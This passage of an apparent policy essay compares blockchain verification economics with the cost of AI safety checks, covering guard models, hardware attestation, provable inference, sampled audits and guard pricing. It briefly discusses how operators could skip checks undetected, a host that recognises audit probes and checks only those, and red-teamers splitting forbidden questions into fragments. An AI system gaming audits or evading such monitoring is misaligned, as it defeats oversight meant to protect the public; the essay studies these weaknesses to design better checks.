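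The Solana Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the network, had reduced these costs for small validators by lending them stake and covering some of their voting fees. According to Blockworks' *The financial woes of small Solana validators*, 72 percent of validators were in the foundation's programme in 2024. One small validator estimated that breaking even took about 65,000 SOL of stake without help with voting fees, and about 6,000 SOL with it. This suggests that fees were a far bigger obstacle than hardware, though it is one operator's estimate and validators in the programme could also receive borrowed stake.

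The Foundation then withdrew much of this support. DL News' *Solana’s validator network is shrinking* reports that from April 2025 the Foundation removed three validators from the programme for every one it added. According to Aldrobi (2026), writing on the network's website, in October 2025 the Foundation began reducing the stake it lends for each SOL a validator attracts elsewhere, from one SOL to half a SOL. The maximum for these loans fell from 100,000 to 50,000 SOL. SolanaFloor's *Solana Validator Independence Grows as Foundation Stake Drops to 5%* (2026) puts the programme's share of all stake at 5 percent, down from 11 percent a year earlier.

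Validators' income was also under pressure. Coin owners can assign their stake to a validator, which may keep part of their rewards as commission. Another participant in the SIMD-0326 discussion observed that many validators charge no commission and rely on what they earn by producing blocks. Those earnings rise with stake, so a large validator can cover its costs without commission more easily than a small one that has to match its rate.

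Hardware played some part. Tomas Eminger of RockawayX, an investor in Solana projects, told DL News that the departing validators used underperforming machines that could not keep up with the network. David Hoffman, a co-founder of the media company Bankless, has long argued that Solana's hardware requirements are too high. However, one of Solana's co-founders reported in November 2026 that a full node had caught up and begun voting within 10 seconds over a mobile connection, using less than one processor core of a tablet (EconoTimes, *Solana Co-Founder Says Mainnet Full Node Joined Voting in 10 Seconds*, 2026). That node started from a ready-made copy of the record, and the test does not show what hardware validators needed in 2023.

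None of these accounts measures how much each cause contributed. Together, they offer stronger evidence from Solana that flat charges drive out small operators than that expensive computation does. Part of the charge was also deliberate. Alpenglow ended the fees on individual votes by moving votes off the blockchain, but its designers added a flat fee to keep "an equivalent economic barrier" and avoid upsetting the network's finances during the change. When a critic suggested charging in proportion to stake, they replied that large validators could then split themselves up at no cost and crowd out the small ones. The flat fee began in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Solana (SOL) Validators Face 0.8 SOL Charge Each Epoch Under Alpenglow* (2026) puts it at 0.8 SOL per epoch, while Solana Compass' *What Solana's Alpenglow Upgrade Changes* puts it at 0.8 SOL per day, compared with about 1.1 before,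 so the size of the saving is unclear.

### Is the decline harmless?

Some of Solana's supporters welcome the smaller number of validators. Dillon Liang, a co-founder of the software firm Blueprint Finance, told DL News that many of the departed validators were of low quality or malicious. Some had allowed trading bots to profit at other users' expense. Max Kaplan of SOL Strategies, a company that holds Solana's coins, doubted that any investor would value the network much more with 1,000 validators than with 500. The validators' geographical spread had not visibly changed. Just over 30 percent of validators were in the United States, and the largest hosting company served about 18 percent.

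Kniep and colleagues, who designed Alpenglow, make a stronger version of this argument. They consider about 100 independent validators with roughly equal stakes best for security, and would rather add geographical variety than more validators. By that standard, 700 validators are plenty, but their stakes are far from equal. The top 19 hold more than a third of all stake (a coefficient of 19), whereas it would take 34 of 100 validators with equal stakes to hold that much.

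Small validators can also influence the network's rules. Helius' *Solana Governance* examined a 2025 vote on a proposal to change how Solana issues new coins. The Solana Foundation had lent about 10 percent of all stake to 897 validators, and that stake went mainly against the proposal, which failed. Many small validators had a say that they would have lost by leaving the network, but much of their voting power came from the Foundation.

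Buterin was concerned about users who run nodes, and a count of validators doesn't measure how many of them there are. When Helius counted 1,414 validators, Solana also had 3,100 nodes that served data to applications without voting. The decline in validators is good evidence that fewer parties vote on blocks, but weaker evidence that fewer people can check them.

### What carries over to AI?

The effect of flat charges should carry over most directly, because it depends on arithmetic and not on anything specific to blockchains. The voting fee is an example of the fixed cost F from the earlier model of safety checks. A yearly licence or audit for every AI operator would have the same effect, even if the check itself used almost no compute. Subsidies can hide the problem for a while, as the Foundation's did. Buterin's margins also matter for anyone who runs a model at home, because a guard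 model that just fits on the graphics card when nothing else is running may be too large for everyday use.

The verifier's dilemma applies as well, with a less favourable balance for AI. A miner that accepts a bad block loses its own reward, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe answer may fall on strangers. Suppose a check costs $4 per thousand answers and, without it, one answer in a million would cause serious harm. An operator that has to pay for all the harm saves money by checking if each case costs more than $4,000. If it pays for only a tenth, the harm has to exceed $40,000 before the check is worthwhile to the operator. (All the figures are assumed.)

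Skipped AI safety checks are also harder to detect than skipped blockchain checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner note that errors on a blockchain are publicly visible, while customers may not be able to see how a cloud service is set up. The invalid blocks of July 2015 exposed the miners who had skipped the check, but a host that switches off a safety check leaves no public trace. Planted errors could help. Teutsch and Reitwießner propose a system that forces a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks, so that checkers always have something to find. An auditor could similarly send a host unannounced harmful test requests, although a host that recognised the tests could run the check only on those.

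Other parts of the comparison fail because all validators check the same public record, while an AI operator checks only its own traffic. Each validator's work grows with the traffic of the whole network. If a large company's chatbot doubles its users, a hobbyist running a model at home has nothing extra to check. Buterin's main reason for limiting a blockchain's capacity therefore doesn't apply to AI, where one operator's growth doesn't directly add to what another has to check.

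Blockchain rules are also exact. Two nodes running the same software should reach the same verdict on the same block, and if they disagree, at least one has made a mistake. Two guard models, however, can disagree about a question on toxic chemicals because their developers chose different limits on what to allow. Jain and colleagues distinguish problems that have a true answer from problems where a group only needs to agree on one. Many safety judgments fit neither description well, because people dispute the right answer and operators don't need to agree. For example, a hospital and a game studio can apply different policies to their models. Validators need to apply the same rules because the record otherwise splits into conflicting versions.

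This freedom makes it easier for small AI operators to keep their own rules, but it also removes the power that Buterin wants users to have. Users who reject an invalid block can make the coins it creates worthless, because a coin has value only if others accept it. A hobbyist who rejects a large laboratory's policy can run another model, but the policy still applies to the laboratory's customers.

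Blockchains and AI safety checks also differ in how much cheating they can tolerate. Kniep and colleagues designed Alpenglow to keep working even if validators with 20 percent of the stake are hostile and validators with another 20 percent stop responding. The honest majority protects everyone who uses the record. A dangerous answer from one unchecked AI model can do harm even if every other operator checks its own model, so AI operators cannot protect one another in this way.

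## Can one party do the expensive work and everyone else verify it cheaply?

Ethereum's developers want to stop making every validator rerun every transaction in a block. Under their plan, a single computer called a prover runs the block and produces a cryptographic proof that the result is correct. The others check the proof, which takes far less computation than running the block. A similar division of labour could help small AI operators if one well-funded party could do the compute-heavy part of a safety check and a hobbyist could confirm the result at home. Some safety tasks can be split this way, but judging whether a particular answer is harmless mostly can't.

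### How a proof replaces the work

The plan depends on a zkEVM. The EVM, or Ethereum Virtual Machine, is the system that runs Ethereum's transactions, and "zk" stands for zero-knowledge, the branch of cryptography that the proofs come from. The Ethereum Foundation's *L1-zkEVM Roadmap 2026* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A node that stores every account's data collects the parts that the new block uses.
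2. A small program takes the block and this data and contains the rules for deciding whether the block is valid.
3. A special virtual machine runs the program.
4. The prover turns that run into a short proof.
5. Validators check the proof before they vote on the block.

An invalid block has no valid proof unless somebody breaks the cryptography, so validators don't have to trust the prover.

The plan doesn't necessarily save computation overall. Suppose N computers check a block, running it costs c, proving it costs P times as much as running it, and checking the proof costs v. The two totals are

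rerunning: N × c

proving: P × c + N × v

A 2025 post on an Ethereum developers' forum, *Relaxing the prover hardware requirements for the next few years*, estimated that proving a computation took about a million times as much work as running it, down from trillions a few years before. Ethereum had roughly 10,000 validators running from homes at the time, by one developer's estimate. For a group of that size, producing one proof would have used at least 100 times as much computation as having every validator rerun the work. But each home validator would have had less computation to do, because it would only have had to check the proof, and the amount each validator must do determines who can take part.

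The idea goes back to Buterin's *Endgame* (2021). Buterin starts from a blockchain whose blocks are so big that only a few dozen or a few hundred computers can handle them, and asks what would make it acceptable. The big producers stay, but others can check and constrain them. Each smaller validator checks one of 100 parts of a block, and two-thirds of the group responsible for a part must approve it. Users check proofs and download random pieces of a block to confirm that its data is public. Small validators can also submit transactions that the next block must include, which stops producers from censoring. If every producer turned hostile, the most they could do is go offline together, and the network would wait until the community paid for one honest replacement.

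*Endgame* allows for two types of proof. A validity proof, such as a zkEVM produces, shows that a block is correct, while a fraud proof shows that part of a block is wrong. With fraud proofs, users accept a block unless somebody demonstrates a fault, so they are safe as long as one honest party is looking for one.

### From 200 graphics cards to one

*Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) set the Ethereum Foundation's targets for provers. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds and needs about 1.5 seconds to spread data across the network, so a prover should prove 99 percent of blocks within 10 seconds. Its equipment should cost no more than $100,000 and draw no more than 10 kilowatts, so that some people can prove blocks at home. Running a validator already required a deposit worth about $80,000, and most houses can draw at least 10 kilowatts.

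In May 2025, the start-up Succinct needed a room full of hardware to come close to proving Ethereum blocks in real time, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) gives results for a preview version of a competing system, OpenVM. A third system, from the developer ZKsync, proved a full day's blocks on one card, according to EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026).

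| Date and system | Graphics cards | Average time | Slower blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Succinct | 200 RTX 4090s | 10.3 seconds | 93% within 12 seconds |
| July 2026, OpenVM | 16 RTX 5090s | 2.4 seconds | 99% within 3.7 seconds |
| July 2026, OpenVM | 4 RTX 5090s | 5.0 seconds | 99% within 9.7 seconds |
| October 2026, ZKsync | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | not given | 99% within 10 seconds |

The developers tested different blocks on different cards, so the table shows the trend better than it ranks the systems. Published costs are less consistent. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports a 45-fold fall in proving costs. *你的钱包真的在验证以太坊吗*, from the newsletter ethpanda, gives both a 15-fold fall during 2025 and a drop from $1.69 per proof to under one cent, which is more than 169-fold.

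These times may still be too slow for live use. According to the Ethereum Foundation, the network's current design leaves 1 to 2 seconds for proving, and an upgrade called Glamsterdam would extend this to between 6 and 9 seconds. OpenVM's average of 5.0 seconds on four cards would fit within the longer window, but its slowest blocks would take too long. On 16 cards, even the slowest block took 4.3 seconds, which would fit.

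Five years after *Endgame*, Ethereum validators still rerun every transaction. In October 2026, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation produced proofs in 6 to 7 seconds on a test network, but told validators to keep running transactions themselves and not to use the proofs in voting (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds*, 2026). Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, has no date yet for the main network (EconoTimes, *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation*, 2026). Buterin expects one more conventional upgrade in 2027 before proofs replace rerunning (The Block, *'It's really not just a blockchain anymore'*, 2026).

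Security is now a bigger obstacle than speed. Many of the fast proof systems relied on mathematical conjectures, some of which researchers have since disproved. Cryptographers rate a system at b bits of security if breaking it takes about 2ᵇ steps. Kadianakis warns that a system advertised at 100 bits might have only 80, which would make an attack about a million times easier (2²⁰). An attacker who could forge proofs could create coins from nothing, so Gold wants validators to check about three proofs of each block, each from a different system.

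### How many honest parties does a job need?

Provers would cost far more to run than the home computers Buterin had in mind in 2021. Buterin's *Formalizing decentralization goals in the context of larger L1 gaslimits* (2025) bases the permitted cost of a job on how many honest parties it needs.

| Type of node | Job | Honest parties needed | Permitted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | checks the chain for one user | one heavy node, to keep the chain running; none for correctness | low enough for every phone wallet and browser wallet |
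| Medium | votes on blocks, or lists transactions that a block must include | about half | roughly what a validator costs now |
| Heavy | builds blocks or proves them | one | higher, but low enough for many competitors and a home power supply |

Under the one-honest-party (1-of-n) assumption, a job stays safe if at least one of its n parties does the work honestly. If each of ten parties independently has an even chance of being honest, the chance that at least one is honest is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. The chance that more than half are honest is only 38 percent. A small group of expensive machines can therefore be enough for proving, but would be a poor choice for voting, which needs an honest majority.

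Buterin still wants heavy nodes to run on about 15 kilowatts or less, so that they fit in a home. If all of them were in data centres, a government could censor the network by pressuring a few companies. He worries less about provers than about block builders, because proving is a "dumb pipe" in which a prover can deliver a correct proof or refuse, but has no authority to abuse. A dominant builder can do some damage even when others can force transactions into its blocks.

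Several developers who replied were not convinced. One pointed out that two or three builders dominate the market today and doubted that there would ever be 100. Another warned that a regional power cut or a new law could hit many specialised nodes at once, which would break the assumption of independence behind the 99.9 percent figure.

### Should provers have to fit in a house?

The limits on provers caused a separate dispute in 2025, when proving blocks in real time took around 100 kilowatts. *Relaxing the prover hardware requirements for the next few years* proposed suspending them for five years. It argued that proving was becoming more efficient so quickly that any concentration would probably be temporary. The concentration would also be reversible, because if governments shut down the large provers, Ethereum could go back to smaller blocks that small provers can handle. As a last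 resort, many machines in different places could share the proving of each block, though this would add some delay. The post would keep strict limits on nodes that store every account's data, because that data keeps growing and smaller blocks would not shrink it. It also argues that Ethereum lost ground to competitors by being too cautious about scaling in 2021.

Critics replied that going back would hurt the people who had come to rely on the larger network. Fees would rise sharply, businesses might suddenly have to close services, and only the richest users could still count on a network that nobody can censor. The post's defender answered that those users could move to cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, and that it made no sense to refuse them capacity now because they might lose it later. One critic then said he also favoured more capacity, but with a defined budget for provers.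 Another participant expected developers to use every improvement to make blocks bigger. If they began with a prover that needed a megawatt, a tenfold gain in efficiency would lead to ten times the traffic, and the prover would still need a megawatt.

Proving today's blocks takes one card, which a household's electricity supply can easily power, so the argument is settled for now. It could return as blocks grow. Ethereum measures computation in gas, and in July 2026 a block could use up to 60 million units, or 5 million a second. The developers' long-term goal, as Sun describes it, is a billion a second, 200 times as much. If the work of proving grew in proportion and cards stopped improving, ZKsync would need 200 cards instead of one, as many as Succinct used in 2025.

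### Auditing a model that many people share

The central question of Buterin's blockchain scheme also applies to AI: how many parties have to do a safety task honestly before everyone benefits?

One party may be enough to find faults in an open-weight model. Every download of a release contains the same parameters, and users can confirm that their copy matches by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Suppose a university discovers that a certain phrasing makes the model explain how to build a weapon. The discovery may take months, but anyone with a copy can confirm it in seconds by running one prompt, so it works like a fraud proof. The finding stands even if a hundred other auditors are lazy or dishonest.

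Operators can also share the cost. An audit costing $174,000, about the assumed price of the red-teaming on Anthropic's probe-based safeguard, would cost 10,000 operators about $17 each. But each operator would rather let the others pay, so somebody has to fund the work. *Endgame* suggests grants for the parties that look for fraud on a blockchain, and grants could also work for audits.

An audit that finds nothing is harder to rely on, because the auditor has no prompt to publish and readers have to trust that the search was competent and thorough. Several independent audits make a serious fault less likely but don't rule it out. The result also covers only the release that the auditor tested, and people often modify open-weight models. Publishing a dangerous prompt gives it to attackers, who can use it on copies that the developer cannot recall. If the auditor tells only the developer,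 everyone else has to take the finding on trust.

Sharing checks works much less well for live traffic. Each conversation is new, so nobody can check it in advance for everyone else, and safety requires every operator to do its own checking. If 1,000 operators are each independently 99 percent likely to run their checks, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent.

### Proving that a check ran

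An outsider who cannot repeat a check on live traffic may still be able to confirm that the operator ran it. Current methods use either special hardware or mathematics.

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the software that controls the machine cannot read or change. The processor can then sign a statement, called an attestation, that a particular program ran there on particular data. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's certificates. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, Google already uses attestation for a private AI service, where a server receives its credentials only after its attestation matches the expected values.

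Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, applied attestation to AI agents. Their system lets regulators examine an agent before its release without seeing the developer's model weights. A planning model first lists the tool calls that the user's request should need. As the agent works, a monitor compares each call with the list and blocks any that differ. A separate language model, the judge, decides whether sending personal data to an outsider would break European or American privacy law. The monitor adds every decision to a chain of hashes:

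cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the hash of record i, seqᵢ is its position in the sequence, ‖ joins the items and H is the hash function. Each value depends on the one before it, so altering or deleting any record changes the final value. The hardware signs that final value along with a hash of the record's structure. Any number of regulators can then check the whole run from one signature, without trusting the developer or each other.

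Duddu and colleagues report an overhead below 1 percent for building the record, comparing calls with the list, hashing and signing. Together, these steps took 18 to 53 milliseconds in runs that lasted from about 3 seconds to almost 4 minutes. The figure excludes a one-time hash of the model weights and the overhead of running models inside the sealed area, which was under 7 percent in earlier benchmarks. It also excludes the judge's own inference, which probably adds the most compute. The judge has 9 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning, while the agents it watched had 8 to 14 billion. Runs with the judge took 29 to 231 seconds, compared with 6 to 117 seconds for runs that only compared tool calls, although the tasks also differed. With KNOX, showing that a reasoning check ran therefore takes little extra compute, but running the check takes as much as before.

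The comparison with the list made no mistakes in the tests. The judge blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the agents but only 81.8 percent of those by a third, and it also blocked 4 to 10 percent of lawful disclosures. When the judge let an unlawful disclosure through, the signature was still valid and the record complete, so regulators who read it would learn that the check had run, even though its decision was wrong.

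They would also have to trust Intel and NVIDIA, which made the chips and hold the signing keys. The design assumes that nobody physically attacks the machine, but researchers have extracted secrets from such chips by tapping the connection to their memory. This is a serious gap if the suspect is the operator, who may have physical access to the machine.

### Proving it without trusting the hardware

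A mathematical proof lets people verify a computation without trusting the chip makers. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the time needed at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Both teams proposed substitutes that need less compute.

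In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a provider publicly commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it rather than from a cheaper substitute. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it can prove responses from Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens a second on one data-centre graphics card. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

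A regulator might only want proof that the guard model ran. If the same multiple applied to guard models, proving a guard that uses 2 percent as much compute as the main model would take 1.4 to 1.9 times the main model's compute. For Anthropic's 2025 guards, which add about 24 percent, the proof would take 17 to 23 times the main model's compute. Activation probes take the least compute to run but would take the most to prove, because the proof has to show that the activations they read are genuine, which means proving the main model's computation as well.

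The benefit is also smaller than on a blockchain. A proof of an Ethereum block can save thousands of validators from rerunning it, but only a few parties have reason to verify a private conversation. If two auditors had the model's weights and suitable hardware, they could each rerun the answer, using about twice the original computation in total, far less than 70 times. A proof is worth the extra computation mainly when the weights are secret or the auditor cannot run the model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a design that would suit such an auditor, since checking the proof takes the same time however large the model is.

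Operators don't need to prove every answer. Suppose an operator first commits to a record of all its exchanges, and an auditor then picks k of them at random and demands proofs. If the operator skipped the check on a fraction s of the exchanges, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With s at 5 percent and k at 100, the chance is 99.4 percent. For a service that gives a million answers a day, 100 proofs would add less than 1 percent to the day's compute, even if each took 95 times as much compute as an ordinary answer. The auditor also needs a way, such as receipts that users keep, to notice exchanges that the operator left out of the record. Sampling can expose an operator that regularly skips its checks, but usually too late to stop a particular dangerous answer.

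On Ethereum, the person who checks a proof is usually the one who would lose money if the block were invalid. A customer who pays for a large model has a good reason to check that the answer didn't come from a cheaper one. But someone who asks a model for help with a weapon has no interest in proof that a guard model ran, so a regulator or another outsider has to check that it did.

### Why a harmless answer has no short proof

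All these methods prove that a certain computation took place. They can prove that a guard model returned the verdict "safe", but not that the verdict was right.

Some claims are hard to establish but easy to check once somebody supplies extra information, called a certificate. Finding out whether 8,051 is prime takes a while by hand, but someone given the factors 83 and 97 can show that it isn't with one multiplication. Formal mathematics works the same way on a much larger scale. If mathematicians write a proof in a proof-checking language such as Lean, a computer can confirm each step, however long the proof took to find. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, which is usually much less work than finding the proof.

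The claim that an answer is harmless covers everything that anyone might do with it:

harmful: there is some realistic use of the answer that causes serious harm

harmless: for every realistic use of the answer, no serious harm follows

One example is enough to prove the first statement, but proving the second requires ruling out every example. Much of the evidence is also outside the text, in what the reader intends, already knows or has asked before. The red-teamers who split a forbidden question into harmless-looking fragments relied on this. A proof also needs an exact definition of harm, which is hard to supply while people disagree about what counts.

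Even when an answer is harmful, there is often no practical way to prove it to others. A security team can show that attack code works by running it on an isolated machine. Nobody should test instructions for a nerve agent by following them, so experts have to judge whether they would work.

Short proofs become possible once somebody replaces "harmless" with a narrower, exact rule. A computer can quickly confirm that an agent's payment stayed under a limit, that an email went only to approved addresses, or that a program meets a formal specification. KNOX's comparison of tool calls with a list is this kind of check, so it could be exact where the judge could not. Operators can use such rules more often if they reorganise risky work around a few well-defined actions. But an exact rule can still be wrong. If an approved list includes a dangerous tool call, the check will let that call through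 every time.

### Who has to be trusted

| Safety task | Cheap for others to verify? | Whom others must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault in a shared model | yes, if the finding is public | at least one auditor, to look for it and report it |
| Declaring a shared model free of serious faults | no | the auditors |
| Showing that a check ran, by attestation | yes | the chip makers, and whoever has physical access |
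| Showing that a check ran, by mathematical proof | yes, but expensive to prove | the cryptography and the software that uses it |
| Showing that an action followed an exact rule | yes | whoever wrote the rule |
| Judging whether an answer is harmless | no | whoever wrote the policy and whoever built the check |

A compute-heavy task need not centralize verification if others can check the result with little compute. A few laboratories could run the largest models and produce the proofs, while universities, journalists and small regulators checked them. Attestation is a partial exception. In KNOX, every record relies on signatures from two companies, so even thousands of independent verifiers would still depend on both.

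Proofs that took less compute would not change whom people have to trust for the last task in the table. Users can choose among policies and checks if several are available, and outsiders can test a published guard model on their own examples. Beyond that, people depend on the judgment of whoever wrote the policy, even if every signature and proof is valid.

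## What checks can users of open-weight models afford, and do the checks bind them?

The hobbyist in the opening example needed a second graphics card because the regulator had asked for a large reviewer. Several open guard models released in 2026 are small enough to run on the first card alongside the main model, and they let users write their own policies. Whether that helps depends on how much memory the operator's machine has, how much traffic needs checking, and whether the operator wants a check at all.

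### Guards for small machines

Memory usually limits a small operator's choice more than computation does, because the guard model shares a machine with the model it checks. OpenAI's download page for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* gives the sizes of the company's two open reasoning guard models. The larger has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, while the smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. The larger therefore needs only about 1.4 times as much computation per token, but more than five times as much memory. It fits on one H100, a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory.

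Newer guards are much smaller. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a guard with 3 billion parameters that runs on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card. The user writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, and the model returns a score for text or an image. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a guard from the company Musubi that has 1.7 billion parameters and scores several categories at once, fast enough for live chat. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes a guard that also answers many policy questions in one pass.

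All three take their policy as input at run time, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, but return scores without written reasoning. Until recently, a guard that needed little compute usually applied somebody else's definition of harm. These models make it easier for users to run such a guard with their own definition. The evidence for their quality comes from their developers. Mistral reports that Shieldstral matches or beats open guards up to seven times its size. Zentropi reports that its model scored 0.766, up from 0.634 for its previous text model, on a test of how well a guard follows the policy it receives, but Zentropi also designed the test.

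The memory figures below are estimates based on 16 bits per parameter for the two small models and a little over 4 bits for OpenAI's. They exclude working memory.

| Guard | Parameters | Memory for parameters | Smallest suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyLM | 1.7 billion | 3.4 GB | a recent laptop |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 6 GB | one 16 GB card |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 21 billion | about 12 GB | one 16 GB card |
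| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 117 billion | about 60 GB | one H100 |

An individual might have a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and no separate graphics card. A main model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes, and the operating system and other programs need several more. The remaining memory is enough for PolicyLM but not for OpenAI's smaller guard model.

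Speed is the other problem. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) points out that open guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters take seconds per request on an ordinary processor. That would be too slow for a busy service, but one person can tolerate the delay. At 5 seconds a check, 100 exchanges a day add about 8 minutes of waiting.

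The same team trained much smaller guards to imitate Llama Guard 3, an open guard from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They used roughly 97,000 prompts from public datasets, which Llama Guard sorted into seven categories of harm. One of the small models classifies a prompt in about 24 milliseconds on a processor. On attacks, the small models did about as well as Llama Guard, within the margin of error, though Llama Guard did better on a cleaner set of test prompts. The smallest model that generates text wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the 600 harmless prompts the team had set aside, compared with 4.8 percent for Llama Guard. That is a difference of only about six prompts.

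These small guards have fixed categories and are not designed to detect jailbreaks or instructions hidden in documents. Their teacher was the best of the candidate guards the team compared, but its F1 score averaged over the categories was only 0.517. Still, the project suggests that the fixed cost of a basic guard can be low when public data and an open teacher supply the labels.

*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) proposes an alternative to running a separate guard model on phones and laptops. A separate guard roughly doubles the computing resources needed, and it delays the reply if it waits for the complete answer. The alternative is a soft prompt, a short sequence of numbers placed before the user's text and trained to make the main model behave more like one with a guard. This adds less than 1 percent to memory and less than 10 percent to compute.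 The method is closer to extra safety training than to a check, since nothing examines the answer afterwards. Robots have even less time to wait, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* argues that a guard that writes out its reasoning first suits them poorly.

A small company with one server has more memory to spare. If the server has one H100 and the main model uses 50 gigabytes, including working memory, 30 gigabytes remain. Any guard in the table except the largest fits in that space. The company would have to buy or rent another card to run the largest.

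A cloud host can run all of these checks. It can also train activation probes, but each probe works on only one model's activations, so a host that serves 50 different models needs 50 sets of probes. A single guard that reads text covers all 50 models, and the host can supply its policy at run time to apply different rules for each customer.

### What a month of checking costs

The next table shows the cost of three ways to rent a check. The assumptions are a 500-token request and a 500-token answer in each exchange, a 1,000-token policy, and 300 tokens of writing by a reasoning check. The individual has 100 exchanges a day, the company 10,000 and the host 10 million. The prices are the US list prices in *Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's price page for its hosted-model service.

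| Rented check | Individual (3,000 a month) | Small company (300,000) | Cloud host (300 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | $0.60 | $60 | $60,000 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | $1.44 | $144 | $144,000 |
| Amazon's own content filter | $1.80 | $180 | $180,000 |

Amazon charges for its filter by the character, and the table assumes four characters per token. An interface that only runs checks costs about half as much, or $84 a month for the company. Even so, the smaller reasoning check costs less than Amazon's ready-made filter, and it follows the customer's own policy.

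These bills are small, but checking answers can cost more than generating them. In Sydney, where AWS lists both models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b costs the same per token as gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose model OpenAI built it from. Under the assumptions above, a thousand answers from gpt-oss-120b cost $0.39 and checking them with its safeguard version costs $0.49, an overhead of 128 percent. With the smaller safeguard model, the overhead is 53 percent. For GLM 5, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z AI, a thousand answers cost $2.10 at American prices, and the larger and smaller safeguard models add 23 and 10 percent. Small operators tend to run small models, so the same check takes a larger share of their bills even when everyone pays the same price per token.

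Detailed policies also add to the cost. Lengthening the policy from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens raises the company's monthly bill for the smaller model from $60 to $249, because the host charges for reading the policy at every check. Operators who run the guard themselves can use software from Zentropi that processes a fixed policy once and reuses the result.

Running a guard on a rented card costs more at this volume. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists a card with 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for the smaller reasoning check, from $0.27 an hour, or $197 for a month of 730 hours. An H100 for the larger check starts at $2.89 an hour on Runpod's Secure Cloud, or $2,110 a month. H100 prices vary a good deal between sellers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an average of $2.74 an hour for actual deals and a median advertised price of $3.53.

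The company would therefore pay about three times as much to run the smaller check on a separate card of its own as to rent it, and about 15 times as much for the larger one. Running its own card becomes cheaper only above roughly 33,000 exchanges a day for the smaller model and 145,000 for the larger, provided the card can handle that many. Large operators reach those volumes easily. Below them, the company faces the idle-card problem from the cost model, which renting by the token largely solves because many customers share the same cards. A guard that fits in spare memory on the company's existing card would cost less than renting or running a separate card.

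### Renting the check

OpenAI offers a free moderation service that scores text and images in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and violence. Operators can use it to check the output of any model. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* model page lists rate limits that rise with a customer's use and spending, from 10,000 tokens a minute on the free tier to 500,000 on the highest.

The individual would stay well within the free tier. The small company would average about 7,000 tokens a minute and exceed 10,000 at busy times, so it would need the second paid tier, which allows 20,000. The cloud host would need almost 7 million tokens a minute, about 14 times the highest published limit. Free moderation therefore subsidizes small operators in a way that a large one cannot fully use, which is evidence against the second claim in the chain.

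The operator gives up some privacy and control. Every exchange passes through OpenAI's computers, which may be unacceptable to a clinic or a law firm. Zentropi cites privacy, security and compliance as reasons to run a guard on one's own machines, although it also sells access to its guards over the internet. OpenAI also chooses the categories and plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. It warns that customers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate their thresholds, but it lists a dated version that they can select to keep behaviour constant.

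OpenAI leaves some of the rules to its customers, telling them to treat the scores as signals for their own policies rather than as automatic decisions to block. A game studio, for instance, can ignore the violence score, but it cannot make the service check for cheating, because no category covers it.

An operator that rents a reasoning check keeps more control over the rules. If it pays Amazon to run gpt-oss-safeguard, it sends Amazon the traffic but writes the policy itself. It can also leave Amazon easily by using another host for the identical model or downloading the model, options it didn't have with a copyright filter from a single supplier.

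Operators may have few hosts to choose from, however. OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to hosts, lists only Amazon and the chip company Groq on its *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page. Groq processed 72 percent of the tokens, and its listed uptime was 81 percent, compared with 99 percent for Amazon. OpenRouter switches customers to the other host when one fails. An operator tied to a single host would have to decide, during each failure, whether to stop answering or to answer without a check.

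### What ROOST changes

A guard model only produces a verdict. An operator also needs to write and test a policy, decide what happens to flagged exchanges, and sometimes have people review them. These costs are mostly fixed, and they are the greatest burden for operators without a safety team.

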